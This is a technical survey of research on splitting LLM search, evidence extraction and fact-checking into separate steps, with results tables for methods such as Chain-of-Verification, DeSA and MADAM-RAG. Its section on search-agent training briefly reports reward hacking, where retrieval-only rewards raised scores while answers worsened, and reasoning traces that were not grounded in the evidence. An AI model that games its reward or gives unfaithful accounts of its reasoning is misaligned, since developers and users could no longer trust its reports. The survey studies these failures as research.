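The idea of keeping a model's earlier answer out of its later checks predates most of this work. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B write a draft, plan questions to test the draft's claims, answer those questions and then revise. The model had no retrieval, so it checked its claims from memory.

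"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" compared four versions of a method in which a model checks its draft by writing and answering questions about it. In the joint version, a single prompt produced the questions and answers with the draft in view. In the two-step version, a new prompt answered all the questions without seeing the draft. The factored version also hid the draft, but gave each question its own prompt so that the answers couldn't influence one another. The last version added a separate call to compare each answer with the draft before the model revised it.

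| Version | Lists of people (precision) | Category lists (precision) | Questions with several answers (F1) | Biographies (factual score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with separate comparison | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, though only slightly on the questions with several answers. Dividing the questions further made little consistent difference, and the two-step version did best on the lists of people. The tests were small, with 56 questions about people and 55 about categories.

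Giving comparison its own call raised the biography score from 63.7 to 71.4, the largest gain after the first round of checking. The factored version had left the model to notice inconsistencies while rewriting the biography. This is some of the best evidence that separating comparison helps, although the extra calls also gave the model more text to reason with.

A model can correct its own errors without new information because it often answers individual questions more accurately than it compiles lists. About 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. It often gave a politician's birthplace correctly when asked, yet still put them in a list for the wrong city. The model tends to repeat its draft if the draft is in view.

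The form of the question matters for a similar reason. A yes/no question such as "Was she born in New York?" reveals what the draft claimed, unlike an open question such as "Where was she born?" On the category lists, open questions led to a precision of 0.22 and yes/no questions to 0.19 when each question had its own prompt. In the joint version, where the draft was visible anyway, both led to 0.15.

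Checking also removed some true statements. On the lists of people, the best version cut wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38. That tradeoff may suit a fact-checker but not someone who wants a complete list.

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising*, later combined chain-of-verification with RAG and reported higher scores than earlier systems across several underlying models. The result supports checking in general, but adding checks doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on keeping them separate.

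Using the same retrieved documents for drafting and checking can also undo part of the separation. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model drafts its answer from a set of documents and then answers the checking questions from the same set. It fetches more documents only when its confidence in a check is low. A false passage can therefore mislead both the draft and the check, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Running a new search for each check could avoid this.

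### Copying out the evidence before answering

A model can also separate the steps by picking out relevant sentences and then reasoning from them. To test this in *ALR²*, Li, Verga and colleagues (2024) prompted Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter model, either to answer directly or to give the relevant facts first, on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Without any special training, extracting facts first raised the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA from 45.9% to 53.3% but lowered it on SQuAD from 59.4% to 53.1%. The model extracted about 7.5 sentences per question on both datasets. HotpotQA questions need several facts, but SQuAD questions usually need only one sentence, so the extra sentences on SQuAD were mostly distractors. A different prompt that asked for quotations first produced 2.2 sentences on average. It scored higher than the longer extraction on SQuAD (55.5%) and lower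 on HotpotQA (46.0%).

The extraction was also unreliable. On HotpotQA, 61.1% of the sentences that the model presented as retrieved did not match any sentence in the input, and it recovered only 34% of the facts it needed. Some of the mismatches may be harmless paraphrases, but others changed the answer. One question asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, could control a certain media program. The model produced a statement, absent from the input, that the Siri Remote was compatible with the program, and answered "Siri Remote". The correct answer was the keyboard's function keys.

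It is surprising that such poor extraction helped at all. One likely reason is that the full text stays available while the model answers, at least in the paper's formula for the method, so an error in the notes needn't be final. A judge at degree 3, with only the notes to read, would have no such protection. (A simple program could at least check that every quoted sentence appears in the source.)

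Li and colleagues then trained the model on examples with the supporting sentences marked. Invented sentences fell to 0.29% and recovery of the needed facts rose to 69%. The trained model scored 76.7% on HotpotQA and 72.1% on SQuAD, compared with 68.3% and 64.2% for the same base model trained on the same questions to answer directly. This suggests that the loss on SQuAD came from bad extraction and not from the extra step, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the marked sentences gave one model extra information during training.

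*Micro-Macro Retrieval* (2026) tests a model that saves key facts while it searches, then fetches them one by one as it writes a long answer. Supplying all the saved facts together at the start of the answer lowered exact matches slightly, from 24.12% to 23.38%. Both versions use the same saved facts, so the comparison tests when the model should see its evidence and provides little evidence about whether it should be able to reopen the search.

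### A merger that helped

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, merged claim extraction and query writing, which earlier systems did separately, and got better results. Their system checks a model's answer to a question. In one pass, it extracts the answer's factual claims and writes a search query for each. It then searches the web and, in a separate step, judges each claim against the results.

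When the researchers put the separate steps back, detection of hallucinated sentences got worse in both English and Chinese. But the joint version used a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task, while the separate steps used a prompted 32-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The two versions therefore differed in model and training as well as structure.

The training examples for the joint model came from those same separate steps, followed by a filter that removed poor claims and queries. A version trained without the filter still beat the separate steps, so filtering isn't the whole explanation, and either the fine-tuning or the merger must have helped. The merger could help because a model writing a query in the same pass still has access to the original question and answer. In the separate version, it works from the extracted claim, which may have lost its context.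 The filter flagged about 38% of the extracted claims as unable to stand on their own.

Generating claims and queries in one step carries little of the risk that motivates staged pipelines, since the context doesn't yet contain any retrieved passages. *VeriFastScore* (2025) instead merges claim extraction with verification. It searches the web using each sentence of a response as a query, joins the results into one body of evidence, and then has a model split the response into claims and verify them in a single pass. Search is still a separate step, but the model now extracts claims with the evidence already in its context. This could help it resolve an ambiguous sentence, or bias it toward whatever reading the evidence supports.

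It is also uncertain how much a better verdict step could help. JointCQ's verifier agreed with human labels on 91.4% of 93 claims that the search results could settle, and the paper concluded that the main weakness lay earlier in the pipeline. By contrast, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* counted 56 wrong verdicts on claims whose evidence packets were complete.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies takes a system that searches and compares in one context and separates the two steps without changing anything else. There seems to be no published ablation of this kind for contradiction detection, fact-checking or record matching (deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing).

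The nearest results in those fields come from changing something other than whether the steps are separate. *HalluPeer* varies how much of a paper the judge reads, and the harm from using retrieved chunks depended on the prompt. When the prompt gave worked examples instead of asking for an explicit contrast, accuracy on individual sentences was 0.82 with chunks and 0.81 with the full paper. The novelty checker's ablation varied the search and kept the judge the same. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* normally lets the investigator query the record of an agent's actions, and one variant puts the whole record into the investigator's context instead. In both versions, the investigator gathers the findings and proposes the verdict.

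*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* measures the effect of the program that checks the judge's verdicts afterwards. In one configuration, the program changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". Ten had been right, five became right, and nine were wrong before and after. Only the rule for conflicting evidence did no harm, since all five verdicts it changed had been wrong. The other rules overturned correct verdicts more often than they fixed wrong ones, partly because real claims often need an inference that no single passage states.

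In the table, each arrow runs from the original arrangement to the changed one.

| Study | What changed in the steps | Held equal | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Comparison step removed | Model, questions, altered passages | Amount of reasoning | 78.1% → 66.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Five steps replaced with empty ones | Model, passages, length | Possible formatting failures | 78.1% → 40.1% |
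| Zhang and Niu | Stages merged into one call | Model, instructions, output cap | Number of calls, perhaps length | English 54.7% → 43.3%; Chinese 44.0% → 42.0% |
| *FaithfulRAG* | Thinking and reasoning stage removed | Model, source text | Amount of reasoning | 81.9% → 59.8% |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Planning and answering of checks merged, with the draft in view | Model, questions | Number of calls, example prompts | Precision on lists of people 0.36 → 0.29 |
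| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Comparison merged into the final revision | Model, subjects of the biographies | Number of calls | Factual score 71.4 → 63.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Extraction dropped, direct answer instead (no training) | Model, documents | Amount of text written | HotpotQA 53.3% → 45.9%; SQuAD 53.1% → 59.4% |
| *Micro-Macro Retrieval* | Saved facts supplied together, not during writing | Method of saving facts | Position of the facts in the context | 24.12% → 23.38% |
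| Xu and colleagues (JointCQ) | Merged claim and query step split in two | Search, verdict model | Fine-tuning, model size | Detection got worse |

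## Training a model to search and answer together or apart

Most ablations that separate the steps use an already trained model. Developers can also separate searching from answering during training, by rewarding a model for finding the right documents as well as for giving the right answer. The trained model may still do both in one context, so separate rewards don't by themselves produce a staged pipeline. Separate rewards have usually improved accuracy in experiments so far. There is much less evidence about separating the steps when the system runs, and very little about hallucination.

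### What a reward for the final answer teaches

*Search-R1* (2025) trained agents to run their own searches using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the choices in successful attempts become more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. Two models trained this way improved on ordinary RAG by a relative average of 41% and 20%, with the same retriever and training data.

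A common version of this training has the model attempt each question about five times. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If two of five attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.1 and each wrong one about −0.7. Training then raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, including its queries, so it reinforces bad queries in lucky attempts and discourages good queries that preceded a wrong answer. If all five attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them, even if one found half the evidence. A correct guess from memory earns the full reward, and "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than saying "I don't know".

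In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked Search-R1 whether Portland International Airport and Gerald R. Ford International Airport are both in Oregon. It searched once for the whole question, found a page that placed Portland's airport in Oregon, and answered yes, although the other airport is in Michigan. On yes/no questions, an agent can earn a good deal of reward without looking up the second item.

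In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents go wrong when they choose not to search. They split into steps the output of 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, on four sets of multi-fact questions. In steps without a search, Search-R1 wrote something incorrect 33.98% of the time and R1-Searcher 63% of the time. R1-Searcher's rate was over 72% on questions where it never searched.

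Wu and colleagues count these errors as missing searches. But an agent may also skip a search because it is combining passages it already has, and another search wouldn't fix a mistake in that reasoning. The rates also lack a baseline from the same models before training, so they don't show that the reward caused the errors. R1-Searcher was trained in two stages, first on formatting its search calls and then on answering, so two-stage training evidently doesn't guarantee good searching.

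The agents also searched when they didn't need to. In 27.7% of its search steps, Search-R1 could have answered the query correctly from memory and the earlier context. *SAAS* (2026) found that a model trained with an answer-only reward grew more reliant on search, while *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes models that retrieve evidence, then ignore it and guess. An answer-only reward seems to control search behaviour only loosely, so a model can come to rely on search too much or too little.

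Changing the reward can help without adding a stage. Wu and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model in two ways, once with the ordinary reward and once with a reward that counted a correct answer only if the model had been confident in its search queries. The confidence rule lowered the error rate in steps without a search from 42.04% to 34.71% and raised average accuracy from 30.9% to 34.4%.

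### DeSA: first find, then answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, looked for three faults in agents trained on the answer alone: not searching, repeating a query, and issuing a malformed or empty one. A 3-billion-parameter agent showed at least one of these faults in 23.36% of its attempts. It retrieved text containing the answer in 43.23% of those attempts, compared with 64.48% of the rest. However, hard questions may cause both the faults and the failed retrievals. Two-thirds of this agent's failed retrievals also had none of the faults, so fixing the faults could solve only part of the problem.

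Their method, DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering), has two stages:

1. The agent earns 1 if an accepted answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, and 0 otherwise.
2. Training continues from the resulting model, which now earns 1 only if its final answer exactly matches an accepted one.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version in one stage, with a reward based half on retrieval and half on the answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the 3-billion-parameter model.

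| Test set | Answer reward only (Search-R1) | Both rewards, one stage | DeSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39.7 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
| TriviaQA | 56.5 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| PopQA | 39.1 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.0 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| MuSiQue | 12.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Bamboogle | 23.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Average | 33.6 | 35.0 | 36.3 |

The smaller DeSA model beat Search-R1 by 2.7 points on average, and the 7-billion-parameter version beat it by 2.2 (41.8% against 39.6%). About 60% of the smaller model's gain comes from roughly 14 questions in Bamboogle, which has only 125. The larger model's gain is more convincing because that model beat Search-R1 on all six other test sets.

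Combining both rewards in one stage produced about half of DeSA's gain. Wang and colleagues think the combination gives the model confusing training signals, but they report results only for an equal mix. The choice of retrieval reward mattered about as much as the staging. When they added a penalty for faulty searches to the first stage, the two-stage agent averaged 34.7%, slightly below the one-stage version. These differences are small enough that repeating the training could change the ranking.

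The evidence that DeSA improves searching is stronger. The share of attempts with a fault fell from 23.36% for Search-R1 to 14.60% after DeSA's first stage and 6.96% after its second. The share that retrieved the answer rose from 59.5% to 62.55% and then 64.5%. Nearly half the fall in faults came in the second stage, even though that stage rewarded only the answer. An answer-only reward may be enough to improve search once the model searches competently.

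The first stage, which rewards only retrieval, can't run for long. Answer accuracy peaked after about 50 training steps and then dropped sharply while retrieval kept improving, because the model was increasing its reward in ways that made its answers worse. Starting the second stage after this drop made training slower and less stable, so developers have to monitor answer accuracy during the first stage.

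The retrieval reward has a more basic weakness on comparison tasks, because a passage can contain the correct answer without supporting it. If the question is whether Mars or Venus has more moons, any passage that mentions Mars earns full reward. If the answer is "no", almost any page does. A useful reward would have to check that the agent found the facts about both items being compared.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind to train a 4-billion-parameter model in a single stage in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built 14,000 questions with labelled sub-questions and supporting passages, so that training could detect when a search found a new piece of the evidence. Adding the evidence score to the reward for the whole attempt raised average F1 from 51.25 to 52.64. Giving the extra credit only to the query that found the evidence raised it to 54.34, with the same questions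 and training budget. On separate test questions, the agent trained with this query-level credit found more evidence than the one trained on answers alone, but when the two had similar evidence, they answered about equally well.

So it may be enough to credit searching and answering separately, without training them at different times. No one seems to have directly compared this method with DeSA's two-stage training. With either method, the finished agent is still a one-step pipeline.

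### Separate scores and separate parameters

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupleSearch*, score two decisions separately at each step. The model proposes several plans for what to find out next, and one scorer keeps the most promising. It then writes several queries, and another scorer keeps the most useful search results. On five question sets, this averaged 39.93% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 44.63% with a 14-billion-parameter one. A greedy version that considered only one option at a time averaged 35.87% and 40.36%. (The researchers put the smaller model's relative gain over the best baseline at 25.8%, but their own table gives 11%.)

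Much of this gain could come from trying more options. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 38.62% to 35.35% without the choice among plans and to 36.75% without the choice among searches. The ablation doesn't include a single scorer for both decisions, so it can't show whether separate scores help. Both scorers are also small additions to the model that writes the plans and queries, and are trained together with it.

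*ShiftRAG* (Ko, Jeong and Kim, 2026) separates the parameters instead. One underlying model encodes questions and documents for the search and also writes the answers, but each job can have its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the model. The table gives results on HotpotQA.

| Training | Adapters | Recall in top two results | Exact answers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
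| Both jobs together | Shared | 49.0% | 13.0% | 21 hours |
| Both jobs together | Separate | 52.6% | 47.3% | 23 hours |
| Each job by itself | Separate | 66.0% | 56.1% | 10 hours |

With a shared adapter, encoding documents and writing answers pushed the weights in opposing directions in 84% of updates. The 13.0% figure probably exaggerates the damage, because this version's F1 of 34.3 means that many of its answers partly matched the reference. The versions trained on both jobs together also retrieved worse evidence, which must have made some of their answers wrong. Still, the results are good evidence against training one set of weights on both jobs at once. They don't bear directly on DeSA's problem, since ShiftRAG neither decides when to search nor writes its own queries.

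When it runs, ShiftRAG connects searching and answering more closely than ordinary RAG does. With each passage, the answering mode receives five learned vectors that carry information from the retriever about how the passage relates to the question. Removing these vectors lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 52.3% on HotpotQA and from 30.5% to 24.5% on MuSiQue. The system therefore benefited both from separate training and from passing more information between the steps.

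### A separate note-taker with no training

Liu and colleagues' system, MultiSearch, writes three queries at each step and merges the useful findings into notes. The notes stay in the agent's context alongside the passages, so MultiSearch is at degree 1 on the scale of separation. Besides the reward for its answer, the agent earns small bonuses for using several queries and for notes that contain the correct answer, but only when its final answer earns some credit.

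With a 3-billion-parameter model, MultiSearch averaged 41.6% on the seven test sets used for DeSA. When a separate model of the same size merged the findings instead, the average fell to 35.5%. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the separate model wasn't part of the training. The agent had been trained to write notes that helped it answer, while the separate model was an off-the-shelf model given a prompt. That prompt contained only the question and the documents, so the separate model may also have lacked the agent's reasoning about what information it needed next.

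This explanation is plausible, and it fits Li and colleagues' finding that Command-R extracted evidence much more reliably after training. The MultiSearch result is therefore a reason not to add an untrained extractor to a trained agent, but it doesn't show that a separate extractor would still perform worse if it were also trained for extraction.

Liu and colleagues also ran one of the cleaner tests of separate training signals, training the same system with the same three rewards in two ways. One method added the rewards together before comparing attempts, while the other compared attempts on each reward separately and then combined the results. Keeping the rewards separate raised the average from 38.4% to 41.6% for this model, and by 1.9 to 4.2 points for three others. When the rewards were added first, the bonus for using several queries rose quickly while the other rewards improved more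 slowly, probably because that bonus is easy to earn. The gain from separating the rewards, like the one Huang and colleagues found, came within a single stage of training.

Comparing scores across papers is risky, however. MultiSearch averaged 37.4% even with single queries, no notes and only the answer reward, which is more than the full DeSA method scored with the same base model. Differences in the rest of the training setup can evidently outweigh the gain from DeSA's two stages.

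### Correct answers and supported answers

These studies mostly measure whether the final answer matches a reference. An agent that finds more of the evidence has less to fill in from memory, so better search training probably prevents some hallucinations, such as the claim about the two airports. But exact match gives no credit for declining to answer, so it scores a confident wrong answer the same as "I don't know". It also gives full credit for a correct guess that no passage supports. DeSA, DecoupleSearch and MultiSearch searched Wikipedia without planted errors, so their results don't show how the agents would handle a false passage.

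In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at whether trained agents use what they retrieve. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the reasoning after each search was grounded in the results. On Natural Questions, 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and DeSA were almost equally accurate (48.0% and 46.8%), but Search-R1's reasoning passed this check 68.5% of the time and DeSA's 25.5%.

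The low scores should not be attributed to the two stages. A variant of Search-R1 trained for output format was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (48.8%) and passed only 24.1% of the time. Its final reasoning contained the answer in just 3.2% of cases, against 80.8% for ordinary Search-R1, so it may have written very little before answering. A model can use a passage without writing down how. But the low scores mean a reader can't rely on these agents' written reasoning to check whether an answer came from the evidence.

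Zhou and colleagues then added rewards for faithful reasoning to the answer reward in the same training run. The resulting model grounded around 14% more of its reasoning in the search results than a similar Search-R1 model did, and it was also more accurate.

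## Systems that fix the evidence before anything is judged

Ammann and colleagues use the example of a question asking which of NVIDIA, Apple and Google made the largest profit in 2023. A staged pipeline would collect one figure for each company and check that the figures are comparable before comparing them. Several research teams have measured systems that separate one or two of these steps. The results are mixed and often depend more on how strict the later steps are than on the separation itself.

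### One question, step by step

A full version of the procedure has six steps:

1. Write one search query per company.
2. Run each search separately.
3. Copy out each company's profit with its period, currency and source.
4. Reject any row that doesn't match the question.
5. Compare the remaining figures in a program, or in a fresh model call that sees only the rows.
6. If a row is still empty, decline to name a winner.

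A one-step system can fail at the first search, because a single query about all three companies may find none of their profits. Splitting the question can also go wrong. When Ammann and colleagues let a model write up to five sub-questions, it wrote exactly five for 98.6% of HotpotQA questions, although 67.4% of them need only two facts. Extra queries bring in more distractors, so a program should check that there is one query per company. Separate searches also prevent an agent from stopping halfway, like the one that looked up Portland's airport but not the other airport.

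Suppose the searches produce these rows. The companies and figures are invented.

| Company | Profit | Period | Currency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 41 billion | January to December 2023 | US dollars | Annual report |
| Birch | 44 billion | February 2022 to January 2023 | US dollars | News article |
| Cedar | 39 billion | January to December 2023 | Euros | Annual report |

A model that reads the pages and answers at once could easily pick Birch, which has the largest number. But Birch's figure is mostly for 2022, since some companies, including NVIDIA, name a financial year after the January in which it ends. Step 4 rejects the row, and a new search finds that Birch made 30 billion dollars in the following year. The right answer is Cedar, whose 39 billion euros are worth 42.1 billion dollars at 1.08 dollars to the euro, compared with Alder's 41 billion dollars. Comparing 41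 with 39 without converting the currency would wrongly put Alder first.

A single call could make the same checks, but it doesn't have to, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer whether it had. If the new search finds nothing for Birch, a one-step system may supply a figure from memory or compare only Alder and Cedar without mentioning that Birch is missing. The staged system reports that Cedar made more than Alder and that it has no figure for Birch.

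The procedure has weak points too. A rule that accepts only January-to-December periods would reject every row for a company like Apple, whose fiscal year ends in September. If the rows have no field for the kind of profit, a later step can't detect that it is comparing operating profit with net profit. A false figure with the right period and currency passes every check. Errors also compound across steps, so a question that needs three correct rows has more chances to fail than a question that needs one.

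Ammann and colleagues tested only the first two steps of this procedure, and there seems to be no published test of the whole procedure.

### Moving the search out of the model provider's call

Companies that sell access to language models also sell built-in search. The provider chooses the search engine, runs the search and passes the results to the model, all within one call. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) moves the search into a separate program called Decoupled Search Grounding. When the model issues a query, the program first looks for a stored result from the same query or one with nearly the same meaning. If there is none, it sends the query to an outside search company and returns numbered snippets with their titles and web addresses. The researchers work for DoorDash, the delivery company that runs the system, so they have an interest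 in its success.

The table gives accuracy and the cost of search per 1,000 questions. BrightData and Serper are two of the outside search companies.

| Test | No search | Built-in search | Separate, BrightData | Separate, Serper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.8% | 87.7%, $20.00 | 86.1%, $1.80 | 83.3%, $0.67 |
| FreshQA (answers that change over time) | 56.4% | 72.6%, $20.00 | 68.0%, $1.86 | 67.3%, $0.66 |
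| Shopping queries, general | 91.1% | 93.4%, $7.90 | 93.8%, $0.24 | 93.9%, $0.11 |
| Shopping queries, rare | 83.1% | 87.6%, $10.37 | 86.6%, $0.39 | 87.8%, $0.15 |

The SimpleQA and FreshQA rows average five models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. On FreshQA, built-in search was better for all five models, perhaps because the providers have fresher indexes. In the shopping test, Gemini Flash identified what a customer was looking for. On the rare queries, Serper's 0.17-point lead is well within the margin of error (−0.86 to +1.20).

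The large savings come almost entirely from cheaper search providers. On the shopping queries, switching providers cut costs by a factor of 59 to 70, and reusing stored results cut them by a further factor of 1.22 at most. The cheaper searches weren't always faster. With BrightData, all five models had a longer median answer time on SimpleQA than with built-in search.

The same model still reads the results and answers in one context, so as far as hallucination is concerned, this remains a one-step pipeline. The experiment shows that a developer can take control of the search without losing much accuracy, except on recent events. It doesn't test whether a separate judge would do better.

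It did find that built-in search can break a required answer format, which matters for staged systems. The researchers told the models to give only the answer. Asked whether Asante Traditional Buildings or Gulangyu is larger, Gemini 2.5 Flash without search replied "Gulangyu". With built-in search, it wrote a full sentence and added the island's area. In one run of Claude Sonnet 4 on HotpotQA, 78.1% of the answers with built-in search began with "Based on the search results". The median answer was 353 characters long, compared with 13 when the search was separate. Of the answers marked wrong for not matching the reference exactly, 62.3% contained the correct answer.

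A program that expects a name or a number may reject the reply or misread it, though a person would hardly mind. Aboah Boateng and colleagues couldn't see inside the providers' systems, so they don't know the cause. The effect also makes some accuracy scores hard to interpret. In the main HotpotQA test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 32.6% with built-in search and 43.3% with BrightData, and the format of the answers may explain much of the gap.

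### Condensing documents before they enter the reasoning

Step 3 of the profit example replaces whole pages with short extracts. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering. Whenever the model writes a search query, the system pauses its reasoning and retrieves ten documents. A separate call to the same model reads them and writes a condensed version, and only that version enters the reasoning. The model can search again at any point, so the search isn't fixed in advance.

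The comparison closest to an ablation is with an agent that puts the retrieved text directly into its reasoning. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | No search | Raw documents | Condensed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (198 hard science questions) | 58.1 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (112 programming problems) | 33.0 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.4 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
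| MuSiQue | 9.0 | 13.6 | 16.6 |

On the programming problems, raw documents reduced the number solved from 37 to 30, and condensing them restored it to 37. Condensing seems to have prevented the drop, but searching brought no benefit there. Elsewhere the gains from condensing are small (four questions on GPQA), and one set shows a slight loss.

The two systems also fetch pages differently. The comparison agent receives ten snippets and chooses which pages to open, so it may have read different text. The condensing call also receives the reasoning so far, which helps it select what the model needs next. But if that reasoning already has the wrong company or year, the extract may be based on the same mistake. In the profit example, the extraction step would avoid this problem because it would receive only the query for one company.

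In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a note-taking step to the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent. After each search, GPT-4.1-mini extracts information relevant to the question and adds it to a running set of notes. On 500 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, exact matches rose from 46.4% to 49.0%, and the average number of searches fell from 2.39 to 2.14.

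That gain is 13 questions. GPT-4.1-mini is more capable than the agent it helped, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test the agent as its own note-taker, so the improvement may come from the better model rather than the notes. The agent also sees the latest raw documents, so the notes add to the evidence without filtering it. Still, the result shows that a separate note-taker doesn't always hurt a trained agent, although one did in the MultiSearch experiment. The two note-takers differed in ability, and Sharma and colleagues' agent could fall back on the documents.

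Replacing documents that the agent had already seen with the next best ones raised exact matches to 47.8% but increased the number of searches to 2.50. Combining this change with the notes did slightly worse than the notes alone.

### A separate reader for each document

When documents disagree, a model that reads them all together may favour the answer that appears most often. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with MADAM-RAG, which gives each document its own reader, a separate call to the same model that answers the question from that document alone. Another call, the aggregator, reads these answers, not the documents, and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The readers then receive the aggregator's response and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

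One of their examples asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor with the same name, and a third contains the false date 1998. A good answer gives both true dates and explains that they belong to different people. If four documents were about the player and one about the professor, a single reader might leave out the professor's date.

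The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single prompt containing all the documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong ones.

| Model | False information (FaithEval) | Ambiguous names (AmbigDocs) | Both, plus irrelevant documents (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
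| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every comparison, but its lead was much smaller on the mixed test, which is the closest of the three to a real search. Its accuracy fell as the researchers added more false documents, though it stayed ahead of the alternatives.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from separating the documents, because Wang and colleagues never gave every reader all the documents while keeping the aggregator and the repeated rounds. With Llama on FaithEval, they credit the aggregator with 19 points and the rounds with 5.3. Without an aggregator, going from one round to three added 21.1 points, so the aggregator and the rounds partly do the same job. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation, since MADAM-RAG can make 18 calls for five documents where the ordinary system makes one.

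The design is also an awkward defence against falsehoods. If a reader's only document is false, the reader can check it only against its own memory. The aggregator must then choose between the readers' answers based on their arguments, without seeing the sources. The division makes more sense for the profit question, because each company's figure is in a different document and the readers would only have to report a figure, a period and a currency. However, the researchers didn't test that kind of task.

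### Three ways to judge the same packet

Once the evidence is fixed, a designer still has to decide how to judge it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares several procedures that all read the same complete packet and cannot search. The experiment in which judges ruled on packets without the proper evidence comes from the same paper. The comparison uses 300 real claims, of which 105 are supported, 105 refuted, 45 undecidable from the evidence and 45 subject to conflicting evidence. Each packet usually has eight items, which mix the human annotators' notes on the claim with notes on other claims.

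The simplest procedure asks the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to judge the claim once. The vote of five has the same model judge the claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and takes the majority verdict.

The third procedure is a hearing with several roles. An advocate and a challenger each quote passages that bear on the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then reads each quotation, without being told what it was meant to show, and decides whether it supports or contradicts the claim. The program keeps only the quotations that the auditor reads the same way as the role that proposed them, and derives the verdict from those. If none remain, the hearing abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

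| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Hearing | 164 | 17,244 |
| Single judge, overruled whenever the hearing reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The hearing's design puts it at a disadvantage on claims with conflicting evidence, because it can return that verdict only if the auditor accepts quotations on both sides. This happened in 2 of the study's 958 hearing verdicts, which effectively limits the hearing to about 255 correct verdicts. But the single judge got only 7 of the 45 conflicting claims right, and it still did better than the hearing on the other 255, with 179 correct verdicts to 164.

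Most of the loss came from abstaining. The hearing abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of those. On the 166 claims where the hearing did reach a verdict, it was right 130 times and the judge 121 times. Using the hearing only to overrule the judge therefore helped, but no more than asking the judge five times, which cost slightly less. (Overruling also replaced seven correct verdicts with wrong ones.)

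Some abstentions show how a sensible check can go wrong. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. The judges correctly called the claim refuted. But the program accepted a numerical comparison only if its period appeared in the claim, and this claim didn't mention one, so all six versions of the hearing abstained. Step 4 of the profit example could fail in the same way.

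The checks can also miss an obvious error. In the test without the proper evidence, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included an unrelated note about a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the note accurately as evidence against the claim, the auditor agreed, and the program issued a verdict of "refuted".

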